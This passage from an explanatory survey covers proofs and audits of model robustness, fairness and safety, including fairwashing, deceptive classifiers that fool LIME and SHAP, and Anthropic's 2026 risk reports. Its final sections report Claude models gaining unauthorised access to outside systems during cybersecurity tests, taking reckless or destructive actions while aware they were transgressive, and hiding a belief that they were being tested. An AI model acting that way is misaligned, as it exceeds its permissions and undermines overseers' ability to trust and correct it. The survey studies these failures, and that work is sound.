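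| Attend only to the bracket with the highest score | Close match | Close match | Match breaks down, and the original is slightly worse |

Relying on the four-direction version would lead someone to underestimate robustness to new structures, while relying on the other version would lead them to overestimate robustness to deeper nesting, which is the more dangerous mistake. The latter version had passed the test on new structures, so success on one unfamiliar kind of input did not guarantee success on another.

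Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in code-completion networks trained on Java and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified networks matched the originals less well on the new languages, particularly when predicting closing brackets and words that had appeared earlier in the code. When the researchers simplified an attention head that seemed to copy such words, agreement with the original on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the new languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time.

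A simplification that keeps only the strongest patterns in a network's activations can lose a feature that the network represents weakly but needs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a network trained to report an easy feature and a hard one. The two strongest directions in its activations were enough to report the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. If the network's output on familiar inputs rarely depends on the hard feature, tests on those inputs will not reveal the loss.

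### Describing a kind of input to a verifier

Several problem sets in the verification competition are attempts to express a named kind of input in a form a verifier can handle. Ladner and colleagues describe four approaches, and the table shows α,β-CROWN's results on them.

| Kind of input | How the researchers describe it | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views from a slightly moved camera | The range of each pixel as a detailed 3D model of the room is viewed from nearby positions | 100 | 93 | 6 |
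| Slanted handwritten digits | The images that a trained generator produces from one digit and a range of slants | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Road scenes with a car at a given distance | The images that a trained generator produces from a range of distances and four numbers for the surroundings | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Sentences with the same meaning | A box around the encodings of many rewordings | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

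Geometry gives the most trustworthy description, but with it the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The two generators allow descriptions in terms of concepts such as slant and distance. The verifier joins the generator to the network under test and varies the generator's inputs instead of the pixels. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce from those inputs. It does not cover real road scenes that the generator cannot reproduce, and a counterexample may be an image that no camera would take.

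The sentences come from two safety problems: recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and recognising medical questions that need careful handling. For each sentence, the researchers altered characters and words and had a language model write paraphrases. They then encoded every version as 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. They tried to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in each box, but this was false for 61% of the boxes. These failures are hard to interpret, because a point in the box may correspond to a sentence with a different meaning or to no sentence at all. Even when the proof succeeds, a user's wording may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover whether the encoder, a much larger model, places sentences sensibly.

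The description of a kind of input has to come from outside the model, from a grammar, from physics or from people's judgements. Taking it from the explanation would be circular. For example, if causal abstraction has located a variable for negation inside a language model, one could define negated sentences as those for which this variable is "true". But if the model does not treat "hardly" as a negation, this definition excludes sentences with "hardly", and the guarantee omits exactly the inputs on which the model is likely to fail.

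People's judgements can at least measure how good a description is. Suppose a company collects 299 new rewordings of a question from its users and finds that all of them fall inside a verified box. It can then be 95% confident that the box contains at least 99% of rewordings from the same source. Running the classifier on the same 299 rewordings would support an equally strong claim about its accuracy without a verifier. The advantage of the verified box is that software can check which new sentences fall inside it and refer the rest to a person. Every sentence the classifier handles alone then has a worst-case guarantee, provided that everything in the box has the same meaning.

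## Fair treatment of groups

A proof of robustness can deal with one region of inputs at a time, but a proof of fairness involves comparing groups of people. Someone has to choose a standard for that comparison before a model can be proved to meet it.

### Three standards and what they measure

Suppose again that a lender's model *f* outputs 1 to accept an applicant and 0 to refuse. Let *A* be the applicant's group, also 0 or 1, and let *Y* be 1 if the applicant would repay.

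- **Demographic parity** requires the same acceptance rate in both groups: P(*f* = 1 | *A* = 1) = P(*f* = 1 | *A* = 0). The difference between the two rates is the parity gap.
- **Equalised odds** requires equal acceptance rates among people who would repay, and also among people who would not: P(*f* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = 1) = P(*f* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = 0) for both values of *y*.
- **Counterfactual fairness** requires each applicant to get the decision they would have got as a member of the other group, after changing everything else about them that group membership influences.

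Demographic parity and equalised odds measure only outcomes, so two models that make the same decisions get the same result, however they reach those decisions. Equalised odds is harder to check, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues) uses demographic parity partly because an auditor rarely has this information.

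The two standards can also conflict. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and 60 applicants in group 1 would repay, as would 30 in group 0.

| Whom the lender accepts | Group 1 | Group 0 | Parity gap | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly those who would repay | 60 | 30 | 0.30 | Met |
| 45 who would repay from group 1; all 30 who would repay and 15 others from group 0 | 45 | 45 | 0 | Violated |

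Counterfactual fairness concerns whether group membership causally affects a decision. For example, a lender could accept members of group 1 who live in the north and members of group 0 who live in the south, and reject everyone else. If half of each group lives in each region, and region is unrelated to both group membership and repayment, this lender satisfies both outcome standards. But every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had belonged to the other group.

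That route runs outside the network from group membership to the fields on the form, then inside it from the fields to the decision. Causal abstraction describes only the part inside. If ethnicity affects where people live, a change of ethnicity would change the postcode too, but nobody can work out by how much from the network's weights. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that, similarly, nobody can determine the fairness of explanations from observed data without causal assumptions. A cruder test changes only the group field on the form. It takes only two runs of the model per applicant, but it misses discrimination by postcode.

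### Why the match must hold in each group

An explanation *g* that also outputs a decision for every applicant can support a conclusion about the model's parity gap. Let *d*<sub>*a*</sub> be the disagreement rate in group *a*, the probability that *f* and *g* give different decisions for a member of that group. Their acceptance rates can differ only because of the people they disagree on, so

|P(*f* = 1 | *A* = *a*) − P(*g* = 1 | *A* = *a*)| ≤ *d*<sub>*a*</sub>.

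Replacing the model's two rates with the explanation's therefore changes the gap by at most *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>0</sub>:

|gap of *f*| ≤ |gap of *g*| + *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>0</sub>.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved an exact version of the bound. An error is +1 when only the explanation accepts, −1 when only the model accepts, and 0 when they agree. The explanation's gap minus the model's gap then equals the mean error in group 1 minus the mean error in group 0. Opposite errors within a group cancel out, and so do equal mean errors in the two groups. The bound allows for the case in which nothing cancels.

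The overall disagreement rate is a poor substitute for *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>0</sub>. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 applicants, or 2%, belong to a minority.

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| The explanation accepts | 5,880 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 6,000 |
| The model accepts | 5,880 (60%) | 20 (10%) | 5,900 |
| They disagree on | 0 | 100 (50%) | 100 (1%) |

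The explanation agrees with the model 99% of the time and has no parity gap, while the model has a gap of 0.5. In general, if the overall disagreement rate is *d*, a group that makes up a share *p* of the population can have a disagreement rate as high as *d*/*p*. The minority here makes up 2% of the population, so the overall disagreement rate would have to be below 0.02% to guarantee a rate below 1% in that group.

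A guarantee for demographic parity must therefore limit the disagreement in each group, and a guarantee for equalised odds must limit it in each of the four combinations of group and repayment. A worst-case guarantee of equal outputs meets both requirements because it rules out any disagreement. An average such as interchange intervention accuracy does not, because the failures it averages over can fall mostly on one small group.

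### Explanations that conceal unfairness

A company with an unfair model can exploit this leeway on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, named the practice and showed how to automate it. They trained one model to predict from US census data whether people earn more than $50,000, and another to predict whether offenders in Florida would reoffend. Their program then searched for short lists of if-then rules that reproduced each model's decisions, penalizing any parity gap. Among the lists with at most half the model's gap, they picked the one that agreed with the model most often.

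| Prediction | Groups | Model's gap | Rule list's gap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Women and men | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | Black and white offenders | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by their influence put gender second for the income model and last for the model's rule list. The rule list agrees with the model 90.8% of the time, but the remaining 9.2% is enough to hide 7.2 percentage points of unfairness.

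Testing such an explanation on new people may not expose it. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) examined four datasets, four types of model and four standards of fairness, including demographic parity and equalised odds. In every case, the researchers could find a simple weighted formula that had less than half the model's unfairness and agreed with the model more than 81% of the time, and on one dataset more than 96%. Agreement and unfairness were much the same for people the formula had not been fitted to. In one case, a formula made for a neural network matched it 95% of the time and matched three other types of model 93% to 95% of the time, so the company could have replaced the model and kept the explanation.

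LIME and SHAP can be fooled in a different way, because they explain a model by running it on altered copies of a person's data, and many of these copies look unlike any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that exploit this. Each contained a biased rule that used only race or gender, a harmless rule that used an unrelated feature, and a detector trained to tell real data from altered copies. The classifier applied the biased rule to data that looked real and the harmless rule to everything else. The table shows how often this moved race or gender out of first place in the explanation, and how often the classifier still followed the biased rule on real data.

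| Dataset | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived | Biased decisions, version built for LIME | Biased decisions, version built for SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants in Florida | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The trick needs a fairly accurate detector, and classifiers built to defeat LIME did not work against SHAP. When the harmless rule used two features instead of one, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities. SHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread them over several features when no single one stands out. Still, an explanation could describe such a classifier correctly on every altered copy and be wrong about everybody who applies, so a guarantee has to cover the applicants themselves.

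### Explanations that fit some groups worse than others

An explanation can be less faithful to the model for one group than for others, even when no one has manipulated it. Balagopalan and colleagues trained two types of model on each of four datasets, which covered income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of simple substitute model, and measured how far agreement between explanation and model in the worst-served group fell below the average.

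For LIME, the shortfall ranged from 0.1 to 21.4 percentage points, although overall agreement was always above 85%. For the substitute models, it ranged from 0 to 13.5 points. Both maximums came from comparing five racial groups using neural networks that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. The group with the lowest agreement was not always the smallest. SHAP had no shortfall when it used every feature, because its scores then add up to the model's exact output. A shortfall appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short.

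These shortfalls make a parity audit seem less accurate than it is. An explanation misstates the parity gap by the difference between the groups' mean errors, which was only 0.1 to 4.9 percentage points. But an auditor who knows only the agreement rates has to allow for the possibility that all the errors are in the same direction. Giving extra weight to the examples that LIME first got wrong narrowed the differences on three datasets without removing them. Training tree-shaped explanations on equal numbers of examples from each group made little difference overall.

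### Whether auditors can detect concealment

Honest explanations understate unfairness too, which makes dishonest ones harder to spot. Suppose that in both groups an explanation accepts a share *T* of the people the model accepts and a share *F* of those it refuses. Its acceptance rate in each group is then *F* + (*T* − *F*) × the model's rate, so

gap of *g* = (*T* − *F*) × gap of *f*.

With *T* = 0.95 and *F* = 0.05, a model's gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.18. Shamsabadi and colleagues derived this result and concluded that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing as long as the model itself is unfair.

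They also built a detector for explanations that hide a gap. Such an explanation has to err in opposite directions in the two groups, so *T* and *F* differ between the groups. The detector measures this difference as a KL divergence and raises an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. For one combination of model and explanation on the Florida data, halving the explanation's gap quadrupled the divergence.

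A company that knows about the detector can search for an explanation that stays below the threshold. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested this on a model with a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could still present an explanation with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could present was 0.107, which hides half of the unfairness. A stricter threshold would let the company hide less, but it would also flag honest explanations that happen to fit one group badly.

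Auditors can query the model directly instead of relying on an explanation, but the company can then falsify the model's answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how few false answers are needed. In an audit of 400 people, 200 from each group, one false answer moves the gap between the groups by 1/200, or 0.005, so two can hide a gap of 0.01. If the auditor already knows the true answers for five of the people, the chance that those five include a false answer is about 2.5%.

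Godinot and colleagues cite a case of a company reacting to its auditors. In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, and had run the same searches itself to delete the ads regulators would find.

Their remedy is to make the company provide answers for a much larger pool of people. The auditor then reads a random sample of the answers, using a cryptographic method that hides from the company which ones it reads. The company therefore has to make the whole pool look fair, with some margin for an unlucky sample. In calculations for three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching a company that gave false answers. It did little for a dataset in which the smaller group made up 8% of the pool, where detection remained very unlikely even with 50 known answers. The improvement may also be smaller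 than these figures suggest, because they assume the company gives enough false answers to pass with 80% probability, and it might pass with fewer.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests whether a company's answers are consistent with evidence from other sources. In simulations, the test caught 80% of companies that flipped answers at random and 57% of those that shifted scores. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies auditors who already have some idea of the right answers. According to Godinot and colleagues, this knowledge helps provided the company does not know exactly what the auditor knows.

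None of this prevents a company from passing an audit honestly and then deploying a different model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, assume that the new model must repeat the audited decisions but can otherwise do anything. They proved that the company can always increase the parity gap by at least

(*N* − *B*) / *s*,

where *N* is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, *B* is the number of people in the audit and *s* is the size of the larger group. Take 10,000 people in two equal groups and a model that accepts half of each. The company could accept the 2,500 it refused in one group and refuse the 2,500 it accepted in the other, so *N* is 5,000. After an audit of 400 people, the gap can rise from 0 to at least 4,600/5,000 = 0.92. Real models cannot rearrange their decisions so freely, and the increases that Verma and colleagues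 achieved with actual classifiers were smaller than the formula allows.

### Erasing a concept from the network

Auditing a model's outputs does not establish whether it uses race or gender internally. Distributed alignment search can help determine this by looking for a rotation of the model's activations that isolates a variable. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes a study in which Nguyen and Tan used this method to find where two small language models encoded race. Erasing that part of the activations roughly halved the models' bias, but the result generalized poorly to prompts with a different layout.

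Finding race in one place does not show that it is absent elsewhere. Erasure avoids having to prove that a model ignores a concept, because it removes the concept instead. *LEACE* (2023) gives a method of erasure with a proof. It changes the activations *x* of a layer to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*<sup>+</sup>*PW*(*x* − average of *x*).

Here *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and *W*<sup>+</sup> undoes the rescaling. The subtraction gives every group the same average activations. It also changes the activations the least, in average squared distance, of all edits of this type that equalize the averages.

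Equal averages are exactly what is needed to defeat a linear predictor, one that takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant. The argument goes as follows:

1. Standard measures of a predictor's loss, such as squared error, are convex. This means that the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction.
2. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction for the group's average activations.
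3. If all the groups have the same average activations, this prediction is the same for all of them.
4. A predictor that always gives that one answer would therefore do at least as well, so the activations are of no use for predicting the group.

The converse also holds. If no linear predictor can beat a constant answer on every convex measure, the averages must be equal.

The method equalises the groups' average scores but does not control how many people in each group are above a cutoff. For example, if two members of group 1 have activations of −1 and 1, and two members of group 0 both have 0, the averages are already equal and the method changes nothing. But a rule that accepts everyone above 0.5 accepts half of group 1 and nobody from group 0, a parity gap of 0.5. The same cutoff guesses the group correctly for three of the four people. The theorem does not rule this out because the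 share of wrong guesses is not a convex measure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can remain informative for ranking after the averages have become equal.

Later layers can recover the group perfectly, for example with two units that compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), whose outputs add up to 1 for both members of group 1 and to 0 for both members of group 0. *LEACE* therefore also describes a version that erases the concept at every layer in turn, though the guarantee at each layer still covers only linear predictors.

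Equalised odds raises another difficulty because it compares people with the same outcome. Suppose that among people who would repay, everyone in group 1 has an activation of 1 and everyone in group 0 has −1, and that these values are swapped among people who would not repay. If each group has as many people who would repay as people who would not, both groups have an average activation of zero. Yet among those who would repay, the activation reveals the group exactly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole population from erasure within each outcome.

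### Hiring decisions by language models

Karvonen and Marks tested a similar edit on a realistic task. They asked language models whether to interview job candidates. The prompts contained real CVs that differed only in names and other signs of race or gender, along with instructions not to discriminate. With these plain prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was less than 2% for four models with public weights.

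The gaps grew when the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11%. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6% to 9% when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back. All the gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

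Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed any of this. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They also found none when they looked closely at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal. Arcuschin and colleagues' 2026 finding about religion in loan decisions is similar.

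To reduce the bias, the researchers ran each open model on artificial texts about people of different races and genders, and took the difference between the groups' average activations. After rescaling, this gave a direction *u* for race and another for gender. At every layer and every word, they then replaced the activations *v* with

*v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*,

where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along *u*. Every candidate thus gets the same neutral value in that direction.

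The remaining gaps were usually under 1% and always under 2.5%. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a percentage point for Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two Gemma-3 models.

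This is good evidence, though not a guarantee, that the edit works on prompts like the ones tested, and the edit generalised better than Nguyen and Tan's. Because of the rescaling, *u* generally does not point exactly from one group's average to the other's, so the formula does not make the averages equal and the proof in *LEACE* does not apply. The study also covered only two races and two genders, and mostly left out job descriptions. The models had looked fair on plain prompts until a few lines about Meta changed the result, which is a reason for caution about untested prompts.

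### Certifying fairness directly

Measuring how often an explanation disagrees with a model in each group requires running the model on members of that group. Those runs already give the acceptance rates, and therefore the parity gap. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 36,900 people from each group are enough to measure the gap to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. So an explanation saves work in checking outcome standards only if a proof bounds its disagreement with the model without sampling.

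The direct methods certify different things:

| Method | What it can certify | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling decisions in each group | The average parity gap, or equalised odds where outcomes are known | Honest answers from the model | Later changes to the model |
| Running a network verifier on two copies of the model | That changing only the group field never changes a decision in a stated region | The weights | Discrimination through postcodes and other substitutes |
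| Concept erasure with *LEACE* | Equal average linear scores in the edited layer | The weights and people's group membership | Cutoffs and non-linear use of the concept |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated calculation about a secret model | The company's cooperation and extra computation | People outside the data used |

Two copies of the model receive the same application except for the group field, and the verifier tries to prove that their decisions agree for every application in the region. A successful proof is a worst-case guarantee, and it needs no data about the population.

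A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince a checker that a statement about its model is true without revealing anything else. The company first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights but keeps them secret. It can then prove that the committed model has a parity gap below some limit on a given dataset. If every later decision comes with a proof that the same model made it, the company cannot swap models after the audit, a swap that was possible in Verma and colleagues' analysis.

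Godinot and colleagues mention several systems of this type, which they note offer strong guarantees but can take a great deal of computation. One proves that a decision tree was trained fairly, and another, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, allows audits that reveal neither the model nor the data.

A proof of fairness can be valid even if the company chose a dataset on which its unfair model looks fair. A system by Franzese and colleagues checks fairness on the data that the model receives in use, so the company can't choose the test cases, but small groups then take a long time to assess. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, measuring its parity gap to within 0.01 by the same inequality takes about 940,000 applications.

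## Safety for deployment

People can write a fairness standard as a formula, even if they dispute which formula to use. Harm is harder to formalize, although researchers have proposed some definitions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on facts that may not appear in the conversation. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would need a reliable way to find beliefs in a network. People would disagree about borderline cases under either rule. A measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints, may work until someone trains a model to reduce it, because the model could learn to discourage complaints rather than avoid harm.

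The inputs are also harder to list. A loan form has fixed fields, but people can type anything into a chatbot, and a model that works as an agent also reads web pages, files and the output of other programs. Some of this text comes from people who want the model to fail. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users bypassed ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, although its developers had evaluated it for months. A saboteur could also build in a trigger that testers have almost no chance of finding.

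A failure rate that a lender would accept can be far too high when the harm is severe. A model that behaves well for 99.9999% of users is still unsafe if it helps the remaining one in a million make a biological weapon.

### How much disagreement a safety claim can bear

Let *H*<sub>*f*</sub> be 1 when the model's response to a request causes the stated harm and 0 when it doesn't, and let *H*<sub>*g*</sub> be the explanation's prediction of *H*<sub>*f*</sub>. The explanation either predicts a harmful response or misses it, so

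P(*H*<sub>*f*</sub> = 1) ≤ P(*H*<sub>*g*</sub> = 1) + P(*H*<sub>*f*</sub> ≠ *H*<sub>*g*</sub>).

The model's harm rate is at most the rate that the explanation predicts plus the rate at which the model and the explanation disagree about harm. Two harmless answers with different wording do not count as a disagreement. The table assumes that the explanation predicts no harm.

| Rate of disagreement about harm | Harmful responses it could miss in a billion requests | Trials without a disagreement needed to certify the rate |
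|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 3 billion |

The last column is for 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a disagreement is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about e<sup>−*np*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *np* reaches log(20), which is just under 3. A test that allows one failure takes about 4.7 million trials to certify a rate of one in a million. A confidence sequence, which lets testers stop at any time, takes more trials than a test of fixed length. If the developer retrains the model to remove a failure, the count starts again, because earlier trials tested a different model.

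As with the parity gap, the trials used to bound the disagreement between the explanation and the model would also certify the harm rate directly. An explanation therefore saves work only if a proof bounds that disagreement without sampling.

A certificate of this kind covers only the distribution from which the trials were drawn. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a failure, which might suggest that it probably fails less than once per million miles on similar roads. The evidence is fairly weak even for similar roads, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. The estimate would also no longer apply if other drivers became more aggressive once they were used to self-driving cars, because road conditions would have changed.

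The measured rate of a failure can depend heavily on the distribution searched. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for such cases. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic then found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. The second search covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents, or one per 120 million transcripts, and no others as severe. Neither figure is the rate in ordinary use. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where the models were told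 they had no internet access but a misconfiguration had connected them to it.

The searches also depended on noticing the harm. In the second search, software flagged 9.2 million transcripts and Claude reviewed them. A trial counts as free of harm only if the people or programs checking it would have recognised any harm in it.

Engineers can sometimes certify a low failure rate by combining parts that are tested separately. Suppose that two detectors screen for malicious requests and each misses at most one in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss at most one in a million. About 3,700 trials of each detector without a miss would support both limits with 95% confidence, whereas testing the pair directly would take three million trials. But attackers look for requests that fool both detectors, and detectors trained on similar data may miss the same requests. In the worst case, the pair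 still misses one in 1,000. A faithful explanation could provide evidence about whether the detectors rely on the same features, which a few thousand trials cannot provide.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. They propose a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI, which has three components:

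| Component | What it provides | For a self-driving car | Most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of what would happen after each of the system's outputs | The car, the road, the weather and other road users | No world model, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable | A ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller core for a backup system | Everything that people might want, in every context |
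| Verifier | A proof or bound showing that the system meets the specification, according to the world model | A check that the car keeps the rules in the modelled situations | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The guarantee can be a proof that harm is impossible or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society decide collectively what limit is acceptable. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, the readable proof. Automated attempts to make a system fail count as level 4 if they use only its inputs and outputs, and level 5 if they also use its internal states. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked after a finite time.

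As with compact proofs, such a guarantee can hold without anyone understanding the network. But people must understand the world model and the specification to judge whether they describe the right world and the right harms.

A world model must also be faithful, but it can be less exact than an explanation in causal abstraction, which must end in a state that matches the network's. What really happens must always be among the outcomes the world model allows. A model that meets this condition is called a sound overapproximation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that prediction is true, a proof can rely on it even when the exact temperature is unknown.

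Critics doubt that anyone can build a sound model of the situations that matter most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Another critic, quoted in *In response to critiques*, points to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that its software would run as designed, but this did not guarantee a safe landing, or even rule out a short circuit stopping the computer.

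Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also show how to allow for errors in it. Suppose that the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step. A system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model then meets it in reality with a probability of at least

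(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *ε* is one in a million, this is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps. Guarantees over long periods therefore need an extremely accurate model, which supports the critics' complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods.

*In response to critiques* defends safety guarantees that cover only a short period. Operators could verify that a system is safe for a limited time, then shut it down unless they can verify it again. They could also pair it with a cautious backup controller. The verifier would then only need to prove that, a couple of steps from now, the backup could still bring the system to safety. Software would compare the world model's predictions with what happens and switch to the backup if they diverged.

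These replies are convincing for a car that can brake but much weaker for a chatbot, because no backup can retract advice that somebody has already read. Overapproximation doesn't solve this either. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours when nobody can predict which one will occur. But if the set includes everything a reader might do with an answer, hardly any useful answer is provably harmless, and if it omits some behaviours, the guarantee fails when somebody does one of them.

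The method looks most practical where the specification is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that a synthesiser never makes anything harmful would be harder, because whether a new molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics alone do not determine.

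### The evidence behind releases in 2026

Anthropic's documents show what a developer relies on in the absence of such guarantees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues in much the same way as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Part of it concerns misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including:

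- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic does not know about, is very unlikely.
- Catastrophic harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about, or that appears only in certain contexts, is likely to be mitigated.
- The analysis of possible threats is sufficient.

Words such as "unlikely" make the argument readable, but they can't be multiplied to get a harm rate. The overall risk rating is also verbal. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document describing the model and its tests, raised the rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same rating. Mowshowitz (2026),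 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that such assessments come down to "vibes" and asks what test result would have crossed one of the company's thresholds for biological risk, but he thinks most of the decisions are good.

Outside review of the argument is limited. Two groups reviewed a pilot version in 2025, one at Anthropic and one at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic, both agreed with its assessment of the risk but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence. METR also reviewed the section on misalignment in the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed passages from it, but it removed nothing.

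Explanations of the models' internal workings have a modest place in this process. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed "exploratory" interpretability work as one of several kinds of evidence that a model could not undermine the company's assessment of it. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release provides a more detailed example. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that the auditors used:

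1. One language model receives an activation from the model under study and describes it in words.
2. A second language model reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

The descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning this in its output. The researchers checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompts. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it.

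This is useful evidence, but there is no proof that the descriptions are faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. A description might help reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about how later layers use it. Testing that would require changing the activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts.

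More worryingly, Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Analyses of its activations indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. Anthropic still rated the alignment risk as low and released Fable, which has stricter safeguards, to the public and Mythos to selected partners. There was a similar finding for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial digest of that model's system card, a pattern of activations labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" appeared when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. People chose that label, however, and it may be plausible without being faithful.

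Under the earlier distinctions, these findings are closest to point estimates, with no worst-case guarantee or statistical certificate that covers use by the public.

### When a model recognises a test

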